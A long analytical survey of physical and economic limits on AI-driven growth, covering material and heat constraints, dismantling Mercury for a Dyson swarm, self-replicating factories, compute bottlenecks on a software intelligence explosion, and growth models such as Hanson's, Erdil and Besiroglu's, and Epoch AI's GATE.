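Binder says caesium and iodine would run out around 100 terawatts and tin near 1 petawatt, which is a fair rounding. Caesium reserves would run out before today's energy supply had doubled twice. But in his interview with Moorhouse, Binder argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier, and that seems right for most of these materials. Reserves grow when prices rise or prospectors find more. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it costs more, and chemists can probably design perovskites without caesium.

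Copper looks likely to run short sooner than Binder suggests. He writes that it would become a problem only after panels covered most of the land, but his own figures put total copper resources, including deposits not yet worth mining, at 1.5 billion tonnes. That is enough for about 1.7 petawatts, or just over a quarter of the land. Designers could use aluminium instead, which is much more common. One estimate is that motors and transformers with aluminium windings are roughly 1.3 times as large and heavy for the same output. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* accepts the extra size but expects them to be lighter. So a copper shortage would make machines bulkier but would not stop anyone building them.

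The one-year lifetime also causes a problem once growth slows, because the owners of the all-land system would have to replace all of it every year, including over five billion tonnes of copper. They would need to recycle nearly all of that copper or switch to more durable designs.

### Fuel and waste heat

Fossil fuels are cheap to turn into power, but burning them would change the climate long before they ran out. An economy that burned eight times as much as today's would emit about 300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Every trillion tonnes warms the Earth by roughly 0.45 °C, so this economy would add more than a tenth of a degree each year. Oil might also run short. One commenter on Binder's first part claims that no assumption about oil resources would allow an economy ten times the present size. The reply is that factories can make oil from coal or natural gas, though they would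 have to expand production a great deal.

Nuclear power emits almost no carbon dioxide, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Spread over the whole Earth, today's 18 terawatts come to 0.035 watts per square metre, which hardly affects the climate. If reactors supplied 6 petawatts, the heat would come to 12 watts per square metre, about three times the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. At 1 petawatt it would be 2 watts per square metre, which would still cause serious warming.

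Solar power heats the planet less than nuclear power because it uses energy that already reaches the Earth. Panels add heat only if they absorb more sunlight than the ground they cover. But if panels absorbed an extra tenth of the sunlight across all the land, they would add about 6 watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth's whole surface, which is roughly half the nuclear figure. Engineers could offset some of this heating by making other surfaces more reflective or by shading the Earth from space.

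Heat and land both become tight constraints somewhere between one and six petawatts of power use, which is six to eight doublings from now. The economy would have to expand beyond Earth to grow much further.

### Taking Mercury apart

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 60 billion times as much as the all-land system would produce. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star to collect the star's energy. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021) recounts that Dyson soon ruled out a solid shell as mechanically impossible. He had in mind many separate objects in orbit, now called a Dyson swarm.

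*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how machines could build a swarm of solar collectors from Mercury. Overcoming the planet's gravity to take it apart completely would require 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which is about three billion years of humanity's present energy use but only 79 minutes of the Sun's output. However, nobody can collect the Sun's output until the swarm exists.

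The answer is a feedback loop. Solar panels on Mercury power the first mines and launchers, which send material into space. Factories turn the material into collectors, and these beam energy back to Mercury to launch more material. Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions:

- The first power source is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that reaches a collector ends up as usable energy on Mercury.
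- A tenth of that energy goes into launching material. The rest goes into processing it, or is lost.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.
- It takes five years to turn material into collectors and put them into orbit.

In "Eternity in Six Hours", Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet's mass removed in the last four years. The finished swarm would surround the Sun at Mercury's present distance and have a mass of 3.9 kg per square metre, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

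On these assumptions, energy barely limits growth. One square metre of collector could gather enough energy in less than three days to launch the material for another. The swarm still doubles only about every eight months because processing takes five years.

The project's length depends heavily on that delay. In a simplified version of the calculation, where launching always takes 9 megajoules per kilogram, as it does at the start, the project lasts about 36 years with five years of processing, about 10 with one year, and about 63 with ten. Starting with a thousandth of the solar panels would add only about seven years. Armstrong and Sandberg do not derive the five years from any factory design, so the 31 years is an example and not a measured result.

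The 31 years also begin only after machines can do all the work. Armstrong and Sandberg expect self-copying machines and AI to be possible within the next few millennia. A superintelligence might make them possible much sooner, but they do not examine that. The Epoch AI essay still praises their paper as a striking example of exploratory engineering.

### The heat on Mercury

The last four years of Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule look impossible as described. To remove nearly the whole planet in that time, launchers would have to lift about 35 kg every second from each square metre of its original surface. The ground would sink by more than 1.5 km a day.

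The launchers would also melt. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post about the paper, calculates that if all the Sun's power went to Mercury and became heat, the surface would have to reach 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. Mercury's rock melts at around 2,000 kelvin, and the most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000.

More efficient launchers would help only to a limited extent. Lifting the planet in four years takes an average of 190 megawatts per square metre of its surface. Even if only 1% of this turned into heat at the surface, the temperature there would reach about 2,400 kelvin.

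The launchers could stay cooler by working more slowly. Suppose that every joule spent on lifting produces one joule of heat, a higher efficiency than Armstrong and Sandberg assume. If the surface radiated that heat at 4,000 kelvin, the job would take about 53 years. It would take about 850 years at 2,000 kelvin and nearly 14,000 years at 1,000 kelvin.

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* considers several ways around this, such as storing the heat inside the planet, which at full power would melt all of Mercury within hours. Another is to blast off large amounts of rock at once and let the surface cool before the machines return. The paper gives no detailed design for any of them.

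One critic of the paper argued instead that focused sunlight can't heat anything above the temperature of the Sun's surface, which is true of mirrors and lenses. Sandberg replied that the collectors would first convert the light into electricity or microwaves, and electricity can heat things to any temperature as long as the power plant releases its waste heat elsewhere. The cooling problem on Mercury remains either way.

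### Smaller and lighter swarms

Much of the difficulty comes from using the whole planet. Armstrong, in *The far future of intelligent life*, calls taking planets apart the conservative assumption, because better materials would make it unnecessary. Sandberg has since come to prefer thin foils that sunlight would hold up against the Sun's gravity. He says these would need so little material that the largest asteroids could supply it.

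Such a foil would weigh about one gram per square metre, so a complete swarm at Mercury's distance would weigh 4 × 10¹⁹ kg, or about a twentieth of Ceres, the largest asteroid. Asteroids also have weak gravity, and together they have far more surface from which to radiate heat. But one gram per square metre is a hundredth of the weight of Binder's plastic film, and the foil would have to collect and transmit energy as well as stay in place.

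A partial swarm avoids most of the heat too. Even 1% of the Sun's power is 200 billion times what humanity uses now. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026), a study of how to lengthen the Sun's life by removing some of its gas, relies on the same feedback loop and estimates that capturing that 1% would take 0.7% of Mercury's mass. This is roughly what a swarm half a millimetre thick would need at Mercury's distance. The study puts its swarm about eight times closer to the Sun, where it would need much less material but the foil would get far hotter.

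Smith's plan is much more modest. It uses Mars because a spacecraft needs a speed change of only 2.8 km/s to enter orbit there, compared with 12.6 km/s at Mercury. Factories on Mars would build 5.5 billion satellites, which within fifty years would supply about as much power as the world used in 2019. Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, but Smith uses 1.88, which is the length of the Martian year in Earth years. Sunlight there is therefore about 50% stronger than he assumes, which helps his case.

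Smith's scenario takes longer than Armstrong and Sandberg's, even though it reaches less than a trillionth of the power. One reason is that Smith expects people and machinery to travel from Earth, with a launch opportunity only every 2.1 years, while Armstrong and Sandberg assume full automation from the start.

Any large swarm would also need constant steering. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), which reports on work by the astronomer Brian Lacki, explains that the collectors have to orbit at many different angles to catch light going in every direction, so their paths cross. If a complete swarm lost its guidance, a typical collector would probably hit another within about one orbit, or 88 days at Mercury's distance. Armstrong and Sandberg consider this manageable because the collectors would have plenty of energy for small corrections, which is reasonable as long as the guidance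 works.

### Which steps have no design?

For most steps of the Mercury project, engineers have something related but nothing close to what the plan needs.

| Step | What exists | What nobody has designed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach Mercury | BepiColombo, a probe that needs nine planetary flybys to get into orbit there | A lander that delivers mines and factories |
| Refine the rock | Smelters on Earth | A complete process for Mercury's crust, which is only about 1% iron |
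| Launch the material | Small electromagnetic launchers | Launchers that keep working as the ground heats up and sinks |
| Copy the machines | Studies on paper | A factory that makes all its own parts |
| Steer the swarm | Constellations of thousands of satellites | Control of a swarm that surrounds the Sun |

Sandberg's main worry is deciding how many of each machine to build at each moment. Binder's planner solves this kind of problem for 71 industries on Earth, but it uses known recipes for everything they make, and nobody has such recipes for industry on Mercury.

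The self-copying factory matters most, because without it there is no feedback loop. John von Neumann showed that such a machine is logically possible. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) explains that it needs one part that builds whatever its instructions describe and another that copies the instructions. If the instructions describe both parts, the machine can build a complete copy of itself and pass the instructions on. The proof assumes a supply of suitable components, but most of the work is making those components from rock.

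In 1980, NASA published a design for a self-copying factory on the Moon, and the engineer Robert Freitas designed a self-copying space probe. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) notes that all such concepts "remain hypothetical to date" and that nobody has proposed one that today's industry could make. A probe could bring its microchips from Earth and copy only the simpler parts, but it would stop multiplying when the chips ran out.

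Experts disagree about how soon this will change. Ellery (2022) is optimistic in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, and *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) considers large probes more achievable in the near future than microscopic ones. Marinko (2026) is sceptical in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*. Metallurgy is a good reason for caution because refineries on Earth depend on air, water and carbon, and most places in the solar system lack at least one of them.

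The size of the self-copying machine also determines how quickly a finished swarm could send probes to other galaxies, the main subject of *Eternity in six hours*. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the machine weighs 30 grams, based on a comparison with acorns, which weigh about a gram and grow into trees that make more acorns. Because of the rocket equation, the fuel a probe needs to slow down on arrival weighs far more than its cargo, so a fusion-powered probe that travels at 80% of the speed of light would weigh 15 tonnes at launch. Launching two probes to each of the 760 million galaxies within reach would take six hours of the swarm's power.

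Freitas's design is the most detailed one cited in "Eternity in Six Hours". Its self-copying part weighs 500 tonnes and takes 500 years to make a copy, mostly because it gathers fuel slowly. A payload that heavy would increase the time needed for the launches from six hours to 11,400 years.

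## Can AI software keep accelerating if hardware does not?

A superintelligence could improve itself before self-copying factories exist, because existing data centres can run better software as soon as somebody has written and trained it. An intelligence explosion inside those data centres would avoid most of the limits on mining, energy and construction. Whether it could happen depends on how much further software can improve before AI researchers need more computers to test their ideas.

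### From recalcitrance to compute

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked how much extra intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He argued that the gains were probably large enough for a fast takeoff, but he had no model for predicting when it would happen or how fast it would be.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question a simple form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

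rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose an AI supplies all the effort, so that doubling its intelligence doubles the effort. If recalcitrance stays the same, the AI's intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, the AI gains the same amount of intelligence every year, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Doublings speed up only if recalcitrance falls.

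Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider such a takeoff very unlikely now, because computing power is limited and companies need about three months to train a new leading model.

Nobody can measure recalcitrance directly, so Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* replaces it with quantities that people can estimate. The report divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimates how much effective compute an AI would need to do 20% of them, and to do all of them. As AIs take over more tasks, research speeds up, which raises effective compute and lets AIs take over still more. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change the assumptions. With Davidson's own settings, the model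 originally predicted that AI would be able to do all human cognitive work in 2040. With newer data, it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s, because both computing power and software have improved faster than he expected.

### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill separate three ways in which AI could speed up its own progress.

| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Physical input | Chance of accelerating on its own |
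|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | Existing chips and electricity | 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies | Months to change the factories, and many more to make the chips | Laboratory tests, refitted factories and new chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining | Years to build a factory | Robots, machine tools, raw materials and new factories | 80% |

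Davidson and colleagues put the chance at 75% for software and chip technology together, and at 90% for all three loops. These are rough judgements that leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

They therefore trust the fastest loop least. Doubling the number of robots can double the rate at which they build more robots, as long as raw materials last, but doubling research doesn't always double progress, because researchers find the easy improvements first.

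Software progress speeds up by itself only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that each doubling of effort brings 1.2 doublings of efficiency, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Suppose AIs do all the research, and doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AIs, which together work twice as fast. At 1.2, if the first doubling of efficiency takes three months, the tenth takes about one month, and all ten take about a year and a half. At 0.8, the tenth would take 14 months and all ten would take six years.

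Ten doublings multiply effective compute about a thousandfold, roughly the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The estimates vary by much more than the difference between 0.8 and 1.2, so the evidence leaves it largely unclear whether progress would speed up or slow down.

Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios that they find fairly plausible. In the gradual one, advances in software and chip design are not enough to accelerate progress, so it starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up only as AI and robots expand chip production. In the bumpy one, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly, and then its improvement slows until better chips, or more of them, arrive. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips.

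### How a shortage of compute could slow research

AI researchers test most ideas by training a model and seeing whether it performs better, which takes computing power. With a fixed number of chips, better researchers could choose and design their experiments more carefully, but they might eventually run out of ways to save computing power.

Economists describe such cases with a constant-elasticity production function:

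research output = [a × Kᵖ + (1 − a) × Lᵖ]^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the computing power available for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, both measured relative to today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how important compute is at the starting point. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0, every experiment needs a fixed amount of labour, and adding labour without adding compute does not raise output. At σ = 1 with equal weights, each doubling of labour raises output by 41%, however much labour there already is.

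If σ is below 1 and hardware stays fixed, even unlimited labour can raise output only to (1/a)^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its starting level. With equal weights, the formula gives:

| Elasticity | A thousand times the labour | A million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times the output | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

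A ceiling on research speed does not rule out a fast takeoff. At 16 times today's pace, ten years of research would take seven and a half months. But ideas get harder to find, so with hardware fixed, progress would slow again once research reached its top speed.

The weights matter almost as much as the elasticity. If companies divide their money well between staff and computers, compute's weight should equal its share of research spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute is the other two thirds, the ceilings in the table fall from 2, 16 and 512 to 1.5, 5 and 38. But if a single slow researcher had all of today's chips, compute would have a very small weight, and adding researchers could speed up the work enormously.

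### Why the estimates disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from how AI companies spend their money. Compute has become much cheaper relative to wages, so companies buy more of it per employee. If compute per employee rises proportionally more than its relative price falls, the elasticity is above 1. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 and estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute.

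Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of computing power, because companies that train larger models may also have to test their ideas on larger models. Each calculation has become cheaper, but an experiment nearly as large as the biggest training run has become more expensive relative to wages. From the same data, they got an elasticity of −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make extra labour useless without more compute.

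What a software explosion would require depends on which of these results is right. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as good ideas don't become too hard to find. If it is below 1, an explosion would require every improvement to make the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since human researchers alone could then have started an explosion.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of each company's training compute, a ratio that one press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption also fixes the number of large experiments a company could run. They acknowledge the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

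Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. That is a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three, though the two sources may categorize compute differently. Using a wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

Newer work has not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest randomly varying research teams' labour and compute to see how their progress changes. Companies could also take the cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour could replace human researchers, but excludes by design any shortage of compute for training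 and experiments.

AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* guessed that abundant AI labour might speed up progress by 2 to 20 times, but stressed how uncertain they were. If these figures are ceilings, they correspond to elasticities of 0.5 to about 0.8, assuming equal weights.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI research could probably speed up a great deal before fixed hardware stopped it from going faster. Epoch AI had pointed to American manufacturing, where one estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 0.7. If the same figure held for AI research, with equal weights on labour and compute, fixed hardware would limit research to about five times its present speed.

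Davidson doubts that such figures apply to AI research. Economists usually measure the elasticity in cases where the ratio of labour to capital has changed only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion might multiply research labour a millionfold. They also tend to find higher values over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise their work. Davidson thinks fast AIs could reorganise theirs in days or weeks.

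The usual estimates also leave out the effect of smarter workers and consider only the effect of more workers. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if every researcher were as good as its best one. This suggests that talent matters a great deal, though eight guesses are weak evidence.

Davidson also argues that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method trains an equally capable model with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that capability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments nearly as large as the biggest models matter, and that these grow as the models do. Davidson answers that the biggest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, so the world can run fewer of these large experiments than it could ten years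 ago, yet software progress has not slowed.

This is good evidence that progress doesn't depend only on the number of very large experiments. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if hardware stopped growing, because total computing power and the number of researchers both rose enormously during those ten years.

Davidson makes the more theoretical point that an unlimited number of AI researchers could do an experiment's calculations in their heads. He accepts that this would be impractical. It also wouldn't help in a data centre with a fixed number of chips, because the AIs' thinking runs on the same chips and would use far more computing power than the experiment.

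Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a fixed supply of compute would barely slow progress at first, but it could become a serious limit after research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this would be five years of progress in one. Davidson and Houlden, who take a software explosion seriously, give about a 60% chance that software alone would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

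### Research taste

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, treats compute differently. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates coding from research taste, which means skill in choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In simplified form:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

A project's experiment throughput, or how much experimental work it gets done, depends on both coding labour and computing power. The model's median setting for the elasticity of substitution between them is about 0.87, so an AI that takes over all the coding soon runs short of compute. The forecasters are very unsure how soon, and their 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is 2 to 201 times.

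Research taste multiplies the output of every other input, so the limit on coding doesn't apply to it. If better taste lets an AI learn twice as much from each experiment, effective research effort doubles on the same chips. Progress can then keep accelerating on fixed hardware if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find, at least until taste reaches its own limit.

A lot therefore depends on how much taste can improve. The model assumes that the best of a thousand researchers has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. If the same pattern continued three times as far above the median, taste would reach about 50 times the median, but nobody has observed a researcher that good.

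Some evidence suggests that AIs are acquiring research taste. In an Anthropic test reported by Cunningham and colleagues, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But Anthropic sells the model it tested, and choosing well within an existing project is easier than deciding what a laboratory should work on for the next year.

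Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, used the model to estimate how long it would take to get from an AI that can do all of a project's coding to superintelligence. With his settings, the model gives a 26% chance that this takes less than a year and a 43% chance that it takes less than three. He raises those chances to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI that designs chips, builds them and automates the rest of the economy.

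This adjustment seems more reasonable for three years than for one. New chip designs could reach data centres within a year, but new chip factories normally take longer to build. A 2026 update by the AI Futures Project improved the modelling and moved its forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI slightly earlier.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't model research taste separately from coding. It therefore forecasts when AI could take over AI research, not how fast takeoff would go afterwards, and it notes that superhuman taste could make takeoff faster than the model implies.

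### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already speed up by itself, with no growth in human staff or computing power. They multiply three numbers:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better software

Progress accelerates if the result is greater than 1. They set the return to research at 1 because AI software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Past models suggest a value of 6.5 for the capability gained from better software. For progress to accelerate, each extra point on the index would therefore have to raise research effort by more than about 15% (1/6.5).

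Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point of model capability actually raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and engineers at Anthropic said that Claude had made them four times as productive, which is about 9% a point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions.

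However, 9% is an average over the whole period, and AI has probably become more useful with each point. If productivity had doubled over the last four points alone, the recent figure would be about 19% a point, above the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which all improvements in AI software together raise efficiency tenfold each year instead of threefold. Using it without changing the other numbers lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough for acceleration. The calculation helps show which numbers matter, but not whether AI is above or below the threshold today. Whitfill and Cunningham themselves call it "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

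Acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose a training run has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient. The run still needs just over half the original computing power, and improving that step further saves almost nothing. Some steps also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

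METR found early signs of such diminishing returns when it had AI agents work on speeding up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Human experts needed roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain, but their returns diminished much less. The agents' results come from a single run, so better agents might not stop at the same point.

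Fixed hardware could also limit what better software achieves. Researchers have found that recent software improvements help large models more than small ones. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe:

capability = the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T

A is the quality of the software and T is the computing power for training. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further does nothing until T also rises. Real software is unlikely to hit such a sharp limit. Researchers may also have found methods that suit large models mainly because they kept getting more computing power. If that growth stopped, researchers (or an AI) would have a strong reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs.

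### How fast hardware is growing

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. The ceiling in the formula above rises in proportion to computing capacity. Even if growth only continued at this rate, a one-year takeoff would raise a 16-fold ceiling to a 53-fold one, unless the experiments also had to get larger.

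A company can also move its existing chips to more useful work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That is much faster than anyone could have built new data centres for the purpose.

But hardware can't keep growing at this rate for long. The energy efficiency of chips doubles only every 2.7 years, so computing capacity that grows 3.3-fold a year needs about two and a half times as much electricity each year. At that pace, AI would take about five years to reach the hundredfold increase in its share of the world's electricity that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider possible. After that, computing capacity could grow only as fast as new power stations and more efficient chips allowed.

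Money sets a similar limit. In late 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, their revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Investors can pay for chips before the revenue arrives, but not on that scale.

Local opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, cancelled projects totalled $85 billion.

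New chip factories are the slowest way to increase supply because each takes years to build. Until more open, the industry can provide more computing power for AI by improving chip designs, getting more chips out of existing factories and giving AI a larger share of production. The last method can't continue indefinitely, because AI's share can't exceed 100%.

The present growth rate shows that hardware can keep growing during a takeoff that lasts a year or more. But people still design the factories, install the machines and approve the power lines, so this rate doesn't show how quickly a superintelligence could build. If robot crews finished chip factories in the three to six months that Binder expects for large factories in general, new hardware could arrive during the takeoff. The crews would also need chipmaking machines to install, which ASML and its suppliers would have to make first.

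## How do models of the whole economy treat the physical step?

Better software raises an economy's output only when it is used, and most of what people buy takes more than chips to make. A model of the whole economy therefore needs an assumption about what it takes to turn a new idea into output. In some models, running one more copy of an AI is enough. Others also require a factory, or a person to do the part that machines can't. These assumptions explain much of the difference between forecasts, which range from less than 2% of extra output over ten years to growth of 45% every year.

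### Machine workers in existing factories

In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, took a standard growth model and added machines that can do any human job:

output = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

L is labour by people and machines, K is buildings, equipment and human skills, M is ordinary computers, and A is the general level of technology. In the model, output grows by 4.3% a year as long as people do all the work. Once machine workers become cheap enough to replace people, output grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. If work that only people can do keeps a 5% share of output, output doubles every 27 months.

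Hanson assumes that the economy can produce any kind of capital instantly and that nothing wears out. He also treats robot bodies as free, so a machine worker costs only as much as its computer, and he assumes that the price of computers halves every two years. Most of the model's rapid growth comes from this falling price. If the price halved every four years, the same formula would give economic growth of 25% a year, and if it stopped falling, only about 4%. That growth therefore depends on chip factories that keep improving, although the model assumes they take no time to build.

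Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, ask how cheap a digital worker must be for the world economy to grow by more than 30% a year, which they call explosive growth. In their simplest model, technology stands still and the economy reinvests a share s of its output:

highest cost per digital worker = $150,000 × s^(10/7)

By one estimate, enough computing to match one human brain costs about $15,000, assuming that takes 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that cost, the economy has to reinvest 20% of its output, which many Western countries have done. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, the economy would have to reinvest all of its output.

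Erdil and Besiroglu leave robots out of the $15,000 because they can't predict how far prices will fall. They mention that an industrial robot costs about $100,000, and adding that in full raises the required reinvestment from 20% to 83%. But a robot that works day and night could replace about four people, which brings the requirement back down to about 30%. Robot bodies therefore make explosive growth harder to reach in this model but don't rule it out.

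A more important assumption is that extra workers can get much more out of existing equipment. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, ten times as many workers in the same factories produce five times as much, compared with 1.8 times as much in Hanson's. Binder estimates that running every American plant every hour of the week would only about double output, and more workers would add little to a steelworks that already runs continuously.

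Economists' measurements don't settle how much equipment matters. Erdil and Besiroglu cite elasticities of substitution between labour and capital from 0.45 to 0.87. The formula for the ceiling on research with a fixed number of chips also applies to production with a fixed number of factories. If capital has a weight of 30%, unlimited workers could raise output 2.7-fold at an elasticity of 0.45 and about 3,000-fold at 0.87. Builders can add factories in the meantime, but at the lower elasticity the speed of construction would be decisive almost from the start.

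Erdil and Besiroglu also consider AI that does research, so that output improves technology and technology raises output. Given their estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, growth keeps accelerating if doubling all the inputs that people can accumulate raises output by at least 60%. Land and other inputs in fixed supply might keep the gain below that, but Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

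### The cost of building in a hurry

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, penalizes building quickly. In the model, computing power and better software determine what share of tasks AI can do and how many digital workers there are. An imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips, AI research and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines.

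The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), gives the cost of adding ordinary capital in a year as:

total cost = I + a × I² / (2K)

I is the capital added, K is the capital that already exists, and a is one year by default. If the world has $100 of capital, adding $10 costs $10.50, and adding another $100 costs $150. Spending $100 in a year adds $73 of capital, and the other $27 is lost to the extra cost of building quickly. (A table in the paper gives the loss as around 70%, which may be the share kept rather than the share lost.) The extra cost rises more steeply for chips, since a chip factory often takes about two years to build. Waste heat also limits how much computing the planner can use.

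The penalty for building ordinary capital quickly matters less than the amount of capital the world needs. The model starts with $450 trillion of capital and $110 trillion of yearly output. If people consumed nothing and spent all their output on buildings and machines, they would lose only about a tenth of it by building so quickly, but the capital stock would still grow by just 15.5% in the first year, after subtracting wear and tear. Faster growth at the start has to come mainly from digital workers who get more out of the existing stock. With the model's default settings, ten times as much labour produces 4.5 times as much output, which looks as generous as Erdil and Besiroglu's assumption.

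Erdil and Besiroglu argue that delays in investment would prevent explosive growth only if capital grew much more slowly than the rest of the economy. Capital growth of 30% a year would be fast enough to avoid this. China's economy has sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached about 15% in single years, so the world would have to double China's peak rate with AI's help. The precedent is weaker than it seems because China could buy machines and copy methods from richer countries, which the world as a whole cannot do.

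Epoch AI reports that growth in the GATE model rises to between 2 and 20 times its usual 3% a year while AI takes over the world's work. Potlogea and Ho (2025) write in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in the model may already exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70% of them.

To slow growth in the model, they then assumed that AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, that investors are unsure how much work AI could ever do, and that workers who lose their jobs to AI never find others. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and still became explosive around full automation.

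Some of the model's results are hard to believe. With the default settings, it forecast growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. It also put the ideal investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate project. Potlogea and Ho offer the model for qualitative insight rather than exact predictions.

GATE's biggest gap on the physical step is its lack of robots. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model lets AI without a body replace human labour in every task, including manual work. None of the three changes tests this assumption. The model also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI. Including that progress would make growth faster.

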